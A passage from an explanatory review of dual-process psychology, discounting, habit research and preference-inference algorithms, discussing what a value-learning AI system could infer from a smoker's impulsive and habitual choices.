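Another criticism comes from De Neys (2023), who in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* disputes the assumption that fast thinking cannot produce certain responses. He calls this assumption *exclusivity*.

Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which people answer each problem twice. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, describes a typical procedure. Before each problem, people memorize a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid. They then have three seconds to give a first answer. Afterwards they pick out the pattern they saw and answer the problem again, with no time limit or pattern to remember. The time limit and memory task are meant to minimize deliberation in the first answer.

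If exclusivity were true, people who ended up with the right answer would usually start with the wrong one and correct it. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Bago and De Neys found in experiments of this kind that people gave the logical answer straight away about 30% of the time, and got it wrong and then corrected it about 10% of the time. So roughly three quarters of the people who finished with the right answer had it from the start.

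Intelligent people may get answers right more through good intuitions than through careful checking. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, in *The smart intuitor* (2020), found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with correct first answers and at 0.22 with correcting wrong ones. Squared, these correlations mean that capacity accounts for about 19% of the variation in the first and 5% in the second. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that statistics interfered when high-capacity people tried to judge by stereotype, which suggests that these people found the statistics more intuitive than the stereotypes.

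People who give the wrong answer often seem to partly notice their mistake. De Neys reviews studies in which they were slower and less confident on problems where intuition and logic conflict than on similar problems where the two agree. This also happened under time pressure or a memory load. He cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which such constraints reduced accuracy on a wide range of problems from 62% to 52%, so deliberation helped, but people achieved most of their accuracy without it.

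One objection is that people might deliberate a little even in three seconds. De Neys accepts that nobody can rule this out, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how little time or how heavy a cognitive load would make deliberation impossible. But he points out that tighter limits usually haven't changed the results. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects that experiments on how one process interferes with another reveal little about what either can do alone.

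There is also better evidence that reflection matters in its own right. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people solved an average of 2.7 out of 8 trick problems. When they were told which answers were wrong and tried again, the average rose to 3.9, which means they fixed about 23% of their errors. They had been able to solve those problems all along but had failed to check their answers. The smoker, too, would probably change some of her orders if the assistant asked whether she was sure.

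The strong theory also has trouble explaining what triggers slow thinking. If people have to reason their way to an answer to discover that their intuition is wrong, slow thinking has already begun. De Neys proposes that fast thinking can produce competing intuitions, and that deliberation begins when none is clearly stronger. On this account, the smoker's urge to smoke and her worry about her lungs may both arise instantly. She deliberates because they are about equally strong, and her wish to quit doesn't come from the deliberation.

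### Which preference is the impulse?

Researchers can say that deliberation improved someone's performance on these puzzles because the puzzles have correct answers. Arithmetic shows that the ball costs 5 cents, whichever process produced the answer. Nothing similar shows that a person should buy fewer cigarettes or give more to charity, so it is risky to apply the results to preferences.

Psychologists disagree about which preferences come from fast thinking. Some think that when people decide whether to share money with an anonymous stranger, their impulse is selfish and self-control makes them generous. Others think that people are generous by impulse and become selfish after thinking about it. A value learner that distrusted impulses would give away more of its user's money if it accepted the first theory than if it accepted the second.

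The experiments give little support to either. De Neys cites an analysis by David Rand, who pooled many studies and found that limiting deliberation increased generous choices by 3.1% on average. When people answer once before deliberating and again afterward, those whose final choice is selfish have usually made the same choice the first time. Similarly, in moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five, most people who choose to save the five do so at once. This conflicts with an influential theory that the refusal to kill is fast and emotional, while the decision to save the greater number requires slow calculation.

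Even a larger effect wouldn't show a value learner whether fast or slow choices better reflect what people value. If time pressure made everyone generous, one person might say that haste had revealed her better nature, and another that it had made him give away money he needed for rent. Evans and Stanovich make a related point when they say that only whole people are rational or irrational. A brain process, such as the one that recognises faces, can only be efficient or inefficient.

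### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from lists of traits to mathematical models of how people choose. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked 128 people to each make 60 choices between two stocks. Four experts rated both stocks as good or bad, and people could see how often each expert had been right. Forst and Glöckner told 67 people to decide quickly and intuitively and the other 61 to take their time and reflect.

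They then compared several models of the participants' choices, response times and confidence. In some models, people follow a step-by-step rule, such as trusting the most accurate expert who prefers one stock to the other. In another, all the pieces of evidence and both options influence one another at the same time until they settle into a consistent pattern. That model fit most people in both groups best. Those who deliberated took longer and chose better, but they showed no sign of switching to step-by-step rules.

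Purcell (2025) reports a similar result from work in progress. A single model gave the best fit for around 70% of people, which suggests that intuition and deliberation may share a mechanism, although a different model was better for a minority. But choosing stocks from a table is very different from resisting a craving. A flexible model can also fit both groups even if they don't share a mechanism, and Forst and Glöckner's instructions may have produced a smaller difference than that between a snap decision and one made after a week of worry.

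Some psychologists would now drop the distinction. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) see little reason to keep it in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*. *Only One?* (2013) remarked that Evans and Stanovich's preferred model looked much like the single-process theory they opposed. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior* recommends testing which features each process has instead of assuming them. De Neys argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that there is no good evidence for choosing between one process and two, and that psychologists don't need to know which is right.

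His later preprint, *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, distinguishes deliberation that holds back a response, produces a new one, justifies one or regulates thinking. This division is more useful to a value learner than the one between fast and slow thinking. If the assistant asks the smoker to think again about her order, she may reconsider it or think of a better excuse for the cigarettes. Both would count as slow thinking, but only reconsidering the order would test her preference.

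### One rule that reverses itself

People feel divided most often when something pleasant now competes with something better later. A single way of valuing rewards can produce this conflict, even though it seems to come from two selves, an impulsive one that takes the treat and a patient one that regrets it.

Psychologists who study how people and animals trade amount against delay often use *hyperbolic discounting*. The present value of a reward is

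V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is its size, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and someone can have 50 now or 80 in five days. The 50 is worth 50 to her, and the 80 is worth 80/(1 + 1) = 40, so she takes the 50. Now add ten days to both delays.

| Offer | Value of the 50 | Value of the 80 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 now or 80 in 5 days | 50 | 40 | 50 |
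| 50 in 10 days or 80 in 15 days | 16.7 | 20 | 80 |

If someone offers her the second choice today, she will plan to wait for the 80. As the dates approach, both values rise, but the value of the 50 rises faster. It overtakes the value of the 80 about three and a third days before she could collect the 50, and she changes her mind. She has used the same formula and k throughout, and only the delays have changed.

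*Exponential discounting*, the standard assumption in reinforcement learning, never produces such a reversal. If each day of delay multiplies value by a constant d, then ten more days multiply the values of both options by d¹⁰, which does not change which is larger.

Economists often use a compromise called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. An immediate reward keeps its full value A, and a delayed one is worth

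V = b·dᴰ·A,

where b is a one-off penalty, below 1, for not being immediate. With b = 0.6 and d = 0.99 per day, 80 in five days is worth 45.6, so the person takes 50 now. With ten days added, the 50 is worth 27.1 and the 80 is worth 41.3, so she would rather wait.

The quasi-hyperbolic formula is also exactly equivalent to a weighted sum of two selves' valuations. An impulsive self, with weight 1 − b, values only immediate rewards, and a patient self, with weight b, discounts exponentially. For an immediate reward, their combined valuation is (1 − b)A + bA = A. For a delayed reward, only the patient self contributes, so the valuation is b·dᴰ·A. These are the values in the original formula, so this is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which no set of choices could show whether a person has one self with a penalty for delay or two selves whose valuations are added.

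An assistant can still use either version to predict that the smoker will leave cigarettes out of next week's order and buy them tonight. Steinhardt and Evans used this kind of model for the woman who put off her paper. The formula doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow the order the smoker places a week ahead or the one she places at the shop.

### Looking for two selves in a scanner

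Since choices can't separate the two readings, Samuel McClure, Laibson and two colleagues scanned people's brains in a 2004 study as they chose between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later. When one of the certificates was available that day, activity increased in regions connected with emotion and reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. The team concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards. Evans and Stanovich cite the study as support for their two types.

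The result has a simpler explanation. People value immediate rewards more than delayed ones, so a region that tracked the value of any reward would also be more active when the reward was immediate.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007. Their participants chose repeatedly between $20 now and a larger amount later, with delays of up to six months. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate her k and calculate what each delayed offer was worth to her. An offer of $40 in 100 days is worth $20 now to someone with a k of 0.01 per day, but only $6.67 to someone with a k of 0.05.

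Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with these personal values. McClure's team had assigned the same regions to the impulsive system. Because the immediate offer was always $20, only the delayed offers could have caused the variation, and a system that ignored delayed rewards wouldn't have responded to them. In a 2010 follow-up, Kable and Glimcher found that the activity tracked the value of both immediate and delayed rewards and didn't depend on whether an immediate one was available.

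Both teams studied small groups, but Kable and Glimcher's study is the better test because it separates the value of a reward from its timing. The results of their follow-up also fit the hyperbolic formula poorly. People didn't reliably make the preference reversals it predicts, and they seemed to discount from the soonest reward on offer instead of from the present. Someone who discounts this way would treat a choice between 50 in ten days and 80 in fifteen the same as a choice between 50 now and 80 in five days.

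The brain could have a single signal for value and still have a separate process of control. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were didn't change. This result separates valuing a reward from acting on that value, rather than an impulsive set of values from a patient one. A smoker with poor control might therefore need help sticking to her choice, and she might not have a separate set of impulsive values for an assistant to learn.

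### Marshmallows and unreliable adults

The best-known experiments on self-control began in the 1960s, when the psychologist Walter Mischel offered young children a treat. They could eat it at once, or get something better if they waited until an adult came back. The usual interpretation is that a reflective layer has to restrain an impulsive one, and that some children have more willpower than others.

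Part of that interpretation is sound. In a 1970 experiment by Mischel and Ebbesen, children waited about eleven minutes on average when the treats were out of sight and about one minute when they could see both. Hiding the treats doesn't change how good they are or how long the adult will be away, so seeing them must itself have strengthened the urge to eat them, as Berridge's work on cues would suggest.

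Later studies have given less support to claims that willpower is a lasting trait or a limited supply. Mischel's group reported that children who waited longer later did better at school. In 2018 Tyler Watts and colleagues found a link about half as strong in a sample of more than 900 children, and it shrank by two thirds when they allowed for family background and early ability. Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control runs down with use began with an experiment in which people gave up on puzzles sooner after resisting chocolate. When 23 laboratories jointly tested the theory on over 2,000 participants in 2016, they found almost no effect.

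Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin (2013) asked whether children who don't wait might have a good reason. Before the marshmallow test, an adult gave each of 28 children some poor art supplies and promised to fetch better ones, and later did the same with stickers. For half of the children, the adult kept both promises. For the others, the adult came back each time with only an apology. In the marshmallow test, the children with the reliable adult waited about twelve minutes on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full fifteen minutes. Those with the unreliable adult waited about three minutes on average, and only one of the 14 lasted the full time.

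Suppose a child starts with no idea whether the adult keeps promises, and estimates the chance that the adult will keep the next one as (promises kept + 1) / (promises made + 2). After two broken promises, the estimate is 1/4, so waiting for two marshmallows is worth half a marshmallow on average, and eating the one on the table is the better choice. After two kept promises, the estimate is 3/4, so waiting is worth one and a half marshmallows on average and is the better choice.

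A value learner that assumed an impulsive layer would misread the first child. It would treat the promised second marshmallow as certain and explain the choice by steep discounting. Preferring one marshmallow now to two in fifteen minutes requires 1 > 2/(1 + 15k), so it would infer a discount rate k above 0.067 per minute. It would then predict that the child would refuse to wait for anyone, and it might try to help by hiding the marshmallow, when the child needs an adult who keeps promises. The study was small, and the disappointed children may also have been upset or have disliked the adult, but those explanations don't require an unusually impulsive child either.

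Giving up halfway can be sensible too, as McGuire and Kable argued in 2013. Suppose the child thinks the adult is equally likely to be gone for five minutes or an hour. At first the expected wait is 32.5 minutes. After six minutes, the child can rule out the short wait, so 54 minutes remain. A child who waits patiently at first and then eats the marshmallow may have learned that the wait will be long, but an observer who sees only the change of mind could mistake it for a failure of willpower.

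Doubt about promises can even produce the hyperbolic formula. If a reward has a constant risk λ per day of falling through, the chance that it survives a delay of D days is e^(−λD), which gives exponential discounting. But people rarely know the risk. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if a person's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + kD), taken over all λ from 0 upwards.

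So the woman who preferred 50 now to 80 in five days, but 80 in fifteen days to 50 in ten, may be unsure how far to trust the person making the offer rather than biased. A value learner can find out by asking her again after ten days. If the promises still stand, she has reason to think the risk is lower than she feared, and her k falls from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 10), or about 0.067. The 80, now five days away, is worth 60 to her, so she still chooses it over the 50, whereas someone with a fixed k of 0.2 would switch to the 50.

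The smoker's evening cigarette could have a similar explanation. If she has tried to quit several times and failed, she may doubt that going without one tonight will lead to healthy lungs in ten years. She would then buy the packet even if she cared a lot about her health and discounted the future very little. Before the assistant attributes her purchase to an impulsive layer, it should ask her how likely she thinks she is to quit.

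## Habits and plans

The smoker might also buy tonight's packet simply because she buys one every night. Experiments on rats make this idea precise. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg et al., 2016) describes a study by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then took the lever away and paired the same food with illness. When the lever came back, rats with moderate training did not press it, but rats with much more training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

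Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains its logic. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rats can't learn anything new about pressing. A rat that stops must be combining two facts: pressing brings food, and the food is now bad. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. If the rat keeps pressing, they call the pressing a habit.

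De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which damage to different parts of a rat's brain affected either habits or goal-directed control, but not both. Long training doesn't always produce a habit. Rats that had a choice between two responses while they were learning stayed goal-directed however long they trained.

### Stored values and worked-out values

Computer scientists have two methods of learning from reward that seem to match these two kinds of behaviour. In *model-free learning*, the agent stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and corrects it after each experience. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives the standard update:

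Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ, where δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, wherever in the brain that signal comes from, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of its next action. As before, δ is the prediction error, and α sets how far that error moves the stored value of the action just taken.

In *model-based learning*, the agent learns what leads to what, and works out the value of an action when it needs it:

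Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, V(s′) is what the agent now expects to gain there, and the sum covers every situation that might follow. If the food becomes bad, V falls and so does the value of pressing. A model-free rat doesn't link the value of pressing to the food's current value in this way. It learned the value of pressing when the food was good, and because the lever was absent during the illness, no prediction error has reduced its stored value for pressing.

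Suppose the smoker orders oat milk every week because her sister, who lives with her, can't drink cow's milk. Ordering oat milk has a stored value of 10, and ordering cow's milk has a stored value of 5. Then her sister moves away, and the smoker pours the oat milk down the sink. If she plans, she switches to cow's milk that week. If she relies on stored values and α is 0.2, each wasted carton lowers the value of ordering oat milk by a fifth, to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. She orders four more cartons before the value falls below 5 and she switches.

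Model-free learning is still useful because looking up a stored value takes much less effort than working through consequences. According to a common theory described by Gershman and colleagues, the brain relies on planning early on, while the stored values are unreliable, and shifts to using those values as they improve.

A craving is not necessarily a habit in this sense. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever before they had ever tasted salt while short of sodium, which a purely model-free learner would not have done.

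### A reward by an unlikely route

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to distinguish the two methods in people. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round they first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. On the second screen they chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. Those chances drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

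A planner and a simple model-free learner choose differently after a rare transition leads to a payout. Suppose every option has seemed to pay out half the time, and then someone chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. With α at 0.2, her estimate for the winning blue symbol rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If she plans, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so she should switch to B, which leads to blue more often. A simple model-free learner credits the win to A, raising A's stored value to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.5, so it chooses A again.

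| Last round | A model-free learner tends to | A model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat its first choice | Repeat its first choice |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat its first choice | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat its first choice |

People used both methods. They repeated choices that had led to a win more often, as a model-free learner would, but the kind of transition also affected their choices, as it would for a model-based learner. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. The balance didn't shift towards habit as the session went on.

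Brain scans of the same people showed that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free values and values from planning, and the influence of planning was stronger in people whose choices showed more of it. If a separate model-free system learned from prediction errors, this activity should have followed model-free errors alone, even in people who planned. Daw and colleagues suggest that the results of planning may help to train the stored values. If this is right, some habits are stored conclusions that people once reached by reasoning, though scans can't show whether dopamine carried the mixed signal.

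### Planning with the wrong map

A person can also look model-free because she has misunderstood the game. Suppose she lands on blue after choosing A and concludes that the routes have swapped. If she wins there, she chooses A again to return to blue. If she loses, she chooses B to avoid blue. She is planning throughout, but her choices match the model-free column of the table.

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare found evidence that many participants have mistaken ideas about the task. They report that more detailed instructions led people to make mostly model-based choices, with little, if any, simple model-free influence. In an earlier presentation of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), 45 participants played a version about either a magic carpet or a spaceship, with a story that gave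 a reason for the rare transitions.

However, a later repeat of the magic carpet version, with 59 people and the same instructions, again found a mixture of model-free behaviour and planning, and excluding those who had misunderstood the task made no real difference. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) found that people who received no explanation of the task's structure were model-free at first, and that explaining it greatly increased planning. So the 61% in the original experiment depends a good deal on how people understand the task.

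Conversely, Collins and Cockburn (2020) point out in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that a model-free learner with some extra memory can pass for a planner. For example, it might treat "I won on blue last time" as a separate situation and store a high value for choosing B in it. It would then switch after a rare win without any planning.

### Trying to give people habits

If habits come from repetition, researchers should be able to create them by making people repeat something. Until 2018, only one published experiment had done so. Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they were full. People who had practiced for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had practiced for three days kept pressing.

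De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training produces stronger habits, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised responding to each signal 33 times were no more likely to keep trying to avoid shocks to that wrist than those who had practised twice.

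Another of the five closely followed Tricomi's design. One group pressed about 2,100 times in a day and the other about 11,400 times over three days. After participants ate their fill of one snack, the one-day group pressed 1.1 fewer times a second for that snack, and the three-day group 1.65 fewer. Both groups changed their pressing for the other snack much less.

People in these experiments sometimes responded for things they no longer wanted, but extra practice didn't make these responses more frequent. De Wit and colleagues note that such responses can come from either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and that the test can't distinguish the two. They also cite studies comparing devaluation tests with the two-step task. People with higher model-based scores adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted. The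 model-free score may therefore not measure habit strength.

Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found no effect of extra training, but most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack. Both teams suggested that one day had been enough to form a habit, so more practice would make little difference. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of those participants still wanted the snack, for instance because they could take it home. In an earlier study, smokers who had just smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes, probably because they knew they would want them later.

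To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Most of their 107 participants sharply reduced their responses for it. Those who adjusted less included 24 of the 55 people trained for one day, but only 12 of the 52 trained for three days. People who adjusted less also tended to rate the losing outcome as more attractive (a correlation of 0.32), and the earlier teams' data showed a similar but weaker pattern with snacks. These correlations are too weak to explain every case of persistence, but if one day of training had created habits, two more days should not have made them less common.

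Human habits show up when people have to respond quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. Extra practice biased them towards the more familiar set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone at two and a half to three seconds. This suggests that people form habits by repetition but can usually override them if they have a little more time.

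Slower tests may therefore miss habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report such a failure in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. That test reverses the effect of an action, so that responding prevents a reward instead of earning it. A habitual response should persist despite this change.

### More than two processes

Collins and Cockburn argue that the division into model-free and model-based learning leaves out too much. Planning alone requires a person to know what she wants, know what leads to what, search through the possibilities, and act on the result. If the smoker keeps ordering oat milk, the cause need not be a stored value. She may have forgotten that her sister has gone, misread the label, or been too distracted to think.

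The parts can also combine. A planner can look two steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond that. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose another combination, in which a habit is a sequence of actions that runs as a unit and a goal-directed process decides whether to start it. The smoker might decide to do her weekly shop based on what she currently wants, then tap through the usual items without considering whether she still wants each one.

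People may also adjust the amount of planning they do to suit their circumstances, as Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter*. If so, how much a person plans in one setting, rather than relying on habit, is a poor guide to how much she plans in another.

The most serious recent challenge is to the idea that habits store values at all. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven data sets covering 594 people, most of whom had to learn which of three keys went with each of several pictures. People who learn from failure should avoid wrong keys they have already tried, and participants did so when they had two or three pictures to remember. When they had six, they were no better at avoiding old mistakes than new ones in most of the data sets, and in two they eventually made the old mistakes more often than new ones.

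None of the models that combined working memory with a standard model-free learner reproduced this pattern. The best one combined working memory with a process that strengthens whatever a person does, right or wrong. In simplified form,

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1 − H(s, a)),

where H(s, a) is the strength of the link between a picture and the key she has just pressed. The formula contains no reward. On its own, this process would never learn the right key, but memory steers people towards right answers often enough for them to become habitual.

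Collins can't rule out that a slower value-learning process also contributes, and pressing keys for pictures is very different from smoking for years. But if everyday habits work this way, frequent behaviour may not reflect even a past preference. If the supermarket's app had put oat milk in the smoker's basket by default, and she had accepted it a few times without noticing, she could now have a habit of ordering something she never valued.

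### What a value learner should infer from a habit

Both accounts of habit give reason to doubt that a habit is especially good evidence of what someone wants, even though she acts on it regularly and without trying to impress anyone. If habits store values, the smoker's orders reflect what oat milk was worth to her when her sister lived there; if they store only repetition, the orders reflect how often she has made them. An inverse reinforcement learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she likes oat milk now, which is out of date. Acting automatically doesn't make that preference a deeper part of her values.

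Human observers make a similar mistake by underestimating other people's habits. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the same route between home and work either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. When the person had made two trips, 94% of observers expected them to take the shortcut, and when the person had made eight, 86% did. Yet in earlier studies of virtual mazes, most people overlooked half the available shortcuts after only nine repetitions. A value learner that underestimates habit in the same way will infer that a man who walks past the shortcut prefers the longer street, though he may only be following his usual route.

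The assistant can tell a habit from a plan by looking for a change in the outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes too. It doesn't have to cause the change, since sisters move away and prices rise anyway. If the smoker drops oat milk from her first order after her sister moves, her earlier orders were probably based on what she expected to do with it. If she keeps ordering it and pouring it away, the assistant has reason to give her earlier orders less weight.

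This test won't work in several common situations:

- Nothing relevant has changed. Stored values and planning then recommend the same thing, and no number of further orders will separate them.
- She doesn't know about the change. If the maker has altered the recipe, even a careful planner will buy the next carton.
- She has another reason to want the outcome. She may be keeping oat milk in for her sister's visits, just as the smokers in the laboratory may have been saving cigarettes for later.
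- The change happened long ago. Stored values may have caught up by then, so her behaviour will look planned.

The assistant often doesn't need to diagnose the habit. It can ask whether she still wants the oat milk and give her a few seconds to answer, instead of offering a button that repeats last week's order. The delay helps by giving her time to use what she already knows about her sister, but this doesn't show that slow choices are better evidence of her values in general.

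Even a perfect diagnosis would not resolve the conflict over cigarettes. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* defines model-free and model-based learning as two ways of maximising the same long-term reward, and in a stable world with enough experience they tend to arrive at the same choices. So the two differ in how they compute what to do, and neither has goals of its own.

Besides, her cigarettes still give her what they gave her last year, whereas illness devalued the rats' food. If a price rise made her switch brands the same day, the assistant would learn that she buys cigarettes deliberately, but not whether she would rather be someone who didn't buy them.

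## Algorithms that look for considered preferences behind impulsive choices

To infer from the smoker's choices whether she would rather stop, an assistant needs a model of how people act against their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds such a model into a working algorithm. One of its examples is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. (This is Owain Evans, Steinhardt's co-author, not the psychologist who worked with Stanovich.)

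### Inferring a preference from a lapse

The test cases are about where to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she eats there instead. No fixed ranking of the restaurants explains this well, because if she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, and if she had preferred the café, she would have kept walking. Beth starts from the same place but takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, and reaches the café.

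Evans and colleagues explain both walks with hyperbolic discounting, which here divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and a second reward one step later, so the algorithm can represent food that is tempting now and unpleasant afterwards. Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and a meal at the café is worth 4 on arrival and 8 a step later.

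| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the farther doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 3 | 1.3 | – |
| Farther doughnut shop | 4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Café by the short route | 6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Café by the long route | 7 | 1.4 | – |

Alice is what economists call *naive*. She assumes she will keep weighing the options as she does at the start, when the short route to the café looks best. At the door of the doughnut shop, she values the doughnuts more than twice as much as the café, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*, meaning she correctly predicts her own later choices. She knows she would stop for doughnuts on the short route, so she takes the long one.

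The algorithm runs this reasoning backwards, from choices to preferences. It considers many combinations of a person's rewards, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations that make her actual route likely. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the fact that she set out for the café implies that she values it more than the doughnuts, and the fact that she gave in at the doughnut shop limits how much more.

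In another test, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions and takes Beth's roundabout route to the café on a third. A learner that allows only for noise infers that she prefers doughnuts and that the trip to the café was an error. The full algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and a higher one when its prior assumed less noise.

These diners are imaginary, so nobody could check what they really wanted, and Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges. When 120 people saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by one of the two walks, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Judges who had not seen the earlier trips more often thought the diner was missing some information or simply liked one branch better, and the algorithm also ranked those explanations above temptation. For the three trips, 54% of 50 judges thought the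 diner preferred the café.

The last result is weak evidence, since 54% of 50 people is 27, only two more than half. Even perfect agreement would show only that the algorithm's inferences match people's everyday assumptions about one another, which can be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. They also had to define "prefers". In their model, a person prefers whatever gives her more reward before discounting, so by definition Alice's later self at the shop door is the one making the mistake.

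### When the bias model is wrong

An algorithm of this kind can find only the mistakes its designers have thought of. The judges considered the possibility that Alice wanted a change, but the model has no variable for variety. It would have to classify someone who likes to alternate between restaurants as noisy, misinformed or weak-willed.

*Human irrationality* (2021) measured how much such errors matter by simulating people with various known biases and then inferring their rewards. The inferences were far less accurate when the learner assumed that a person with some other bias was noisily rational than when it knew the person's actual bias. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead, so she went to a poor reward nearby and never noticed a better one further away. A learner that assumed she was noisily rational inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant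 one.

The learner can also be wrong about what a person could have chosen. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a flashy package because she can't evaluate a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes her choice for the worst one available and updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Similarly, if a corner shop has run out of nicotine gum but the assistant assumes it was on the shelf, it will interpret a smoker's purchase of cigarettes as a rejection of gum.

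*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that an adversary could construct a small bias that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. If those assumptions hold, a designer who slightly improves the model of the person should infer the reward somewhat more accurately, even without a perfect theory of psychology.

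An algorithm that assumes the wrong bias would probably give the smoker the wrong kind of help. Suppose she buys cigarettes because seeing the packets sets off an urge, as Berridge's theory would suggest, and she discounts the future no more than her neighbours do. Evans's algorithm has no variable for cues, so it would attribute her purchases to a high k. It might then wrongly predict that she will neglect her pension, and recommend that she order her cigarettes a week ahead. That could work, but not if the ordering page shows a picture of the packet, which would set off the same urge.

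### A user in two minds

Social media companies face the smoker's problem on a large scale, because they choose what to show each user by predicting what she will click on, watch or reply to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these companies to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Their model gives the user an impulsive side and a reflective side, which they call system 1 and system 2, though they say they don't rely on the psychology usually associated with those names.

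Engagement can be a misleading measure of a feed's value to its user. Suppose each item in a feed takes time that the user values at 1. After each item in Feed A, there is a 0.9 chance that she goes on to the next, so she sees 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items on average. On reflection, each item is worth 0.6 to her, so the net value of a visit is 10 × (0.6 − 1) = −4. In Feed B, the chance that she continues is only 0.5, so she sees two items on average, but each is worth 1.5 to her, and the net value of a visit is 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1. A company that judged feeds by the number of items viewed would pick Feed A.

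A user who foresaw all this would never open Feed A. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for that by letting the reflective side decide whether to visit at all, in the knowledge that the impulsive side will have some control afterwards. During a visit, her reflective side still wants more after each item with probability q. Once it has had enough, she stays only for as long as her impulsive side reaches for the next item, which it does each time with probability p. If an item is worth v on average while she is still interested, and each item again costs one unit, the expected number of items is

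T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her expected gain is

S = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

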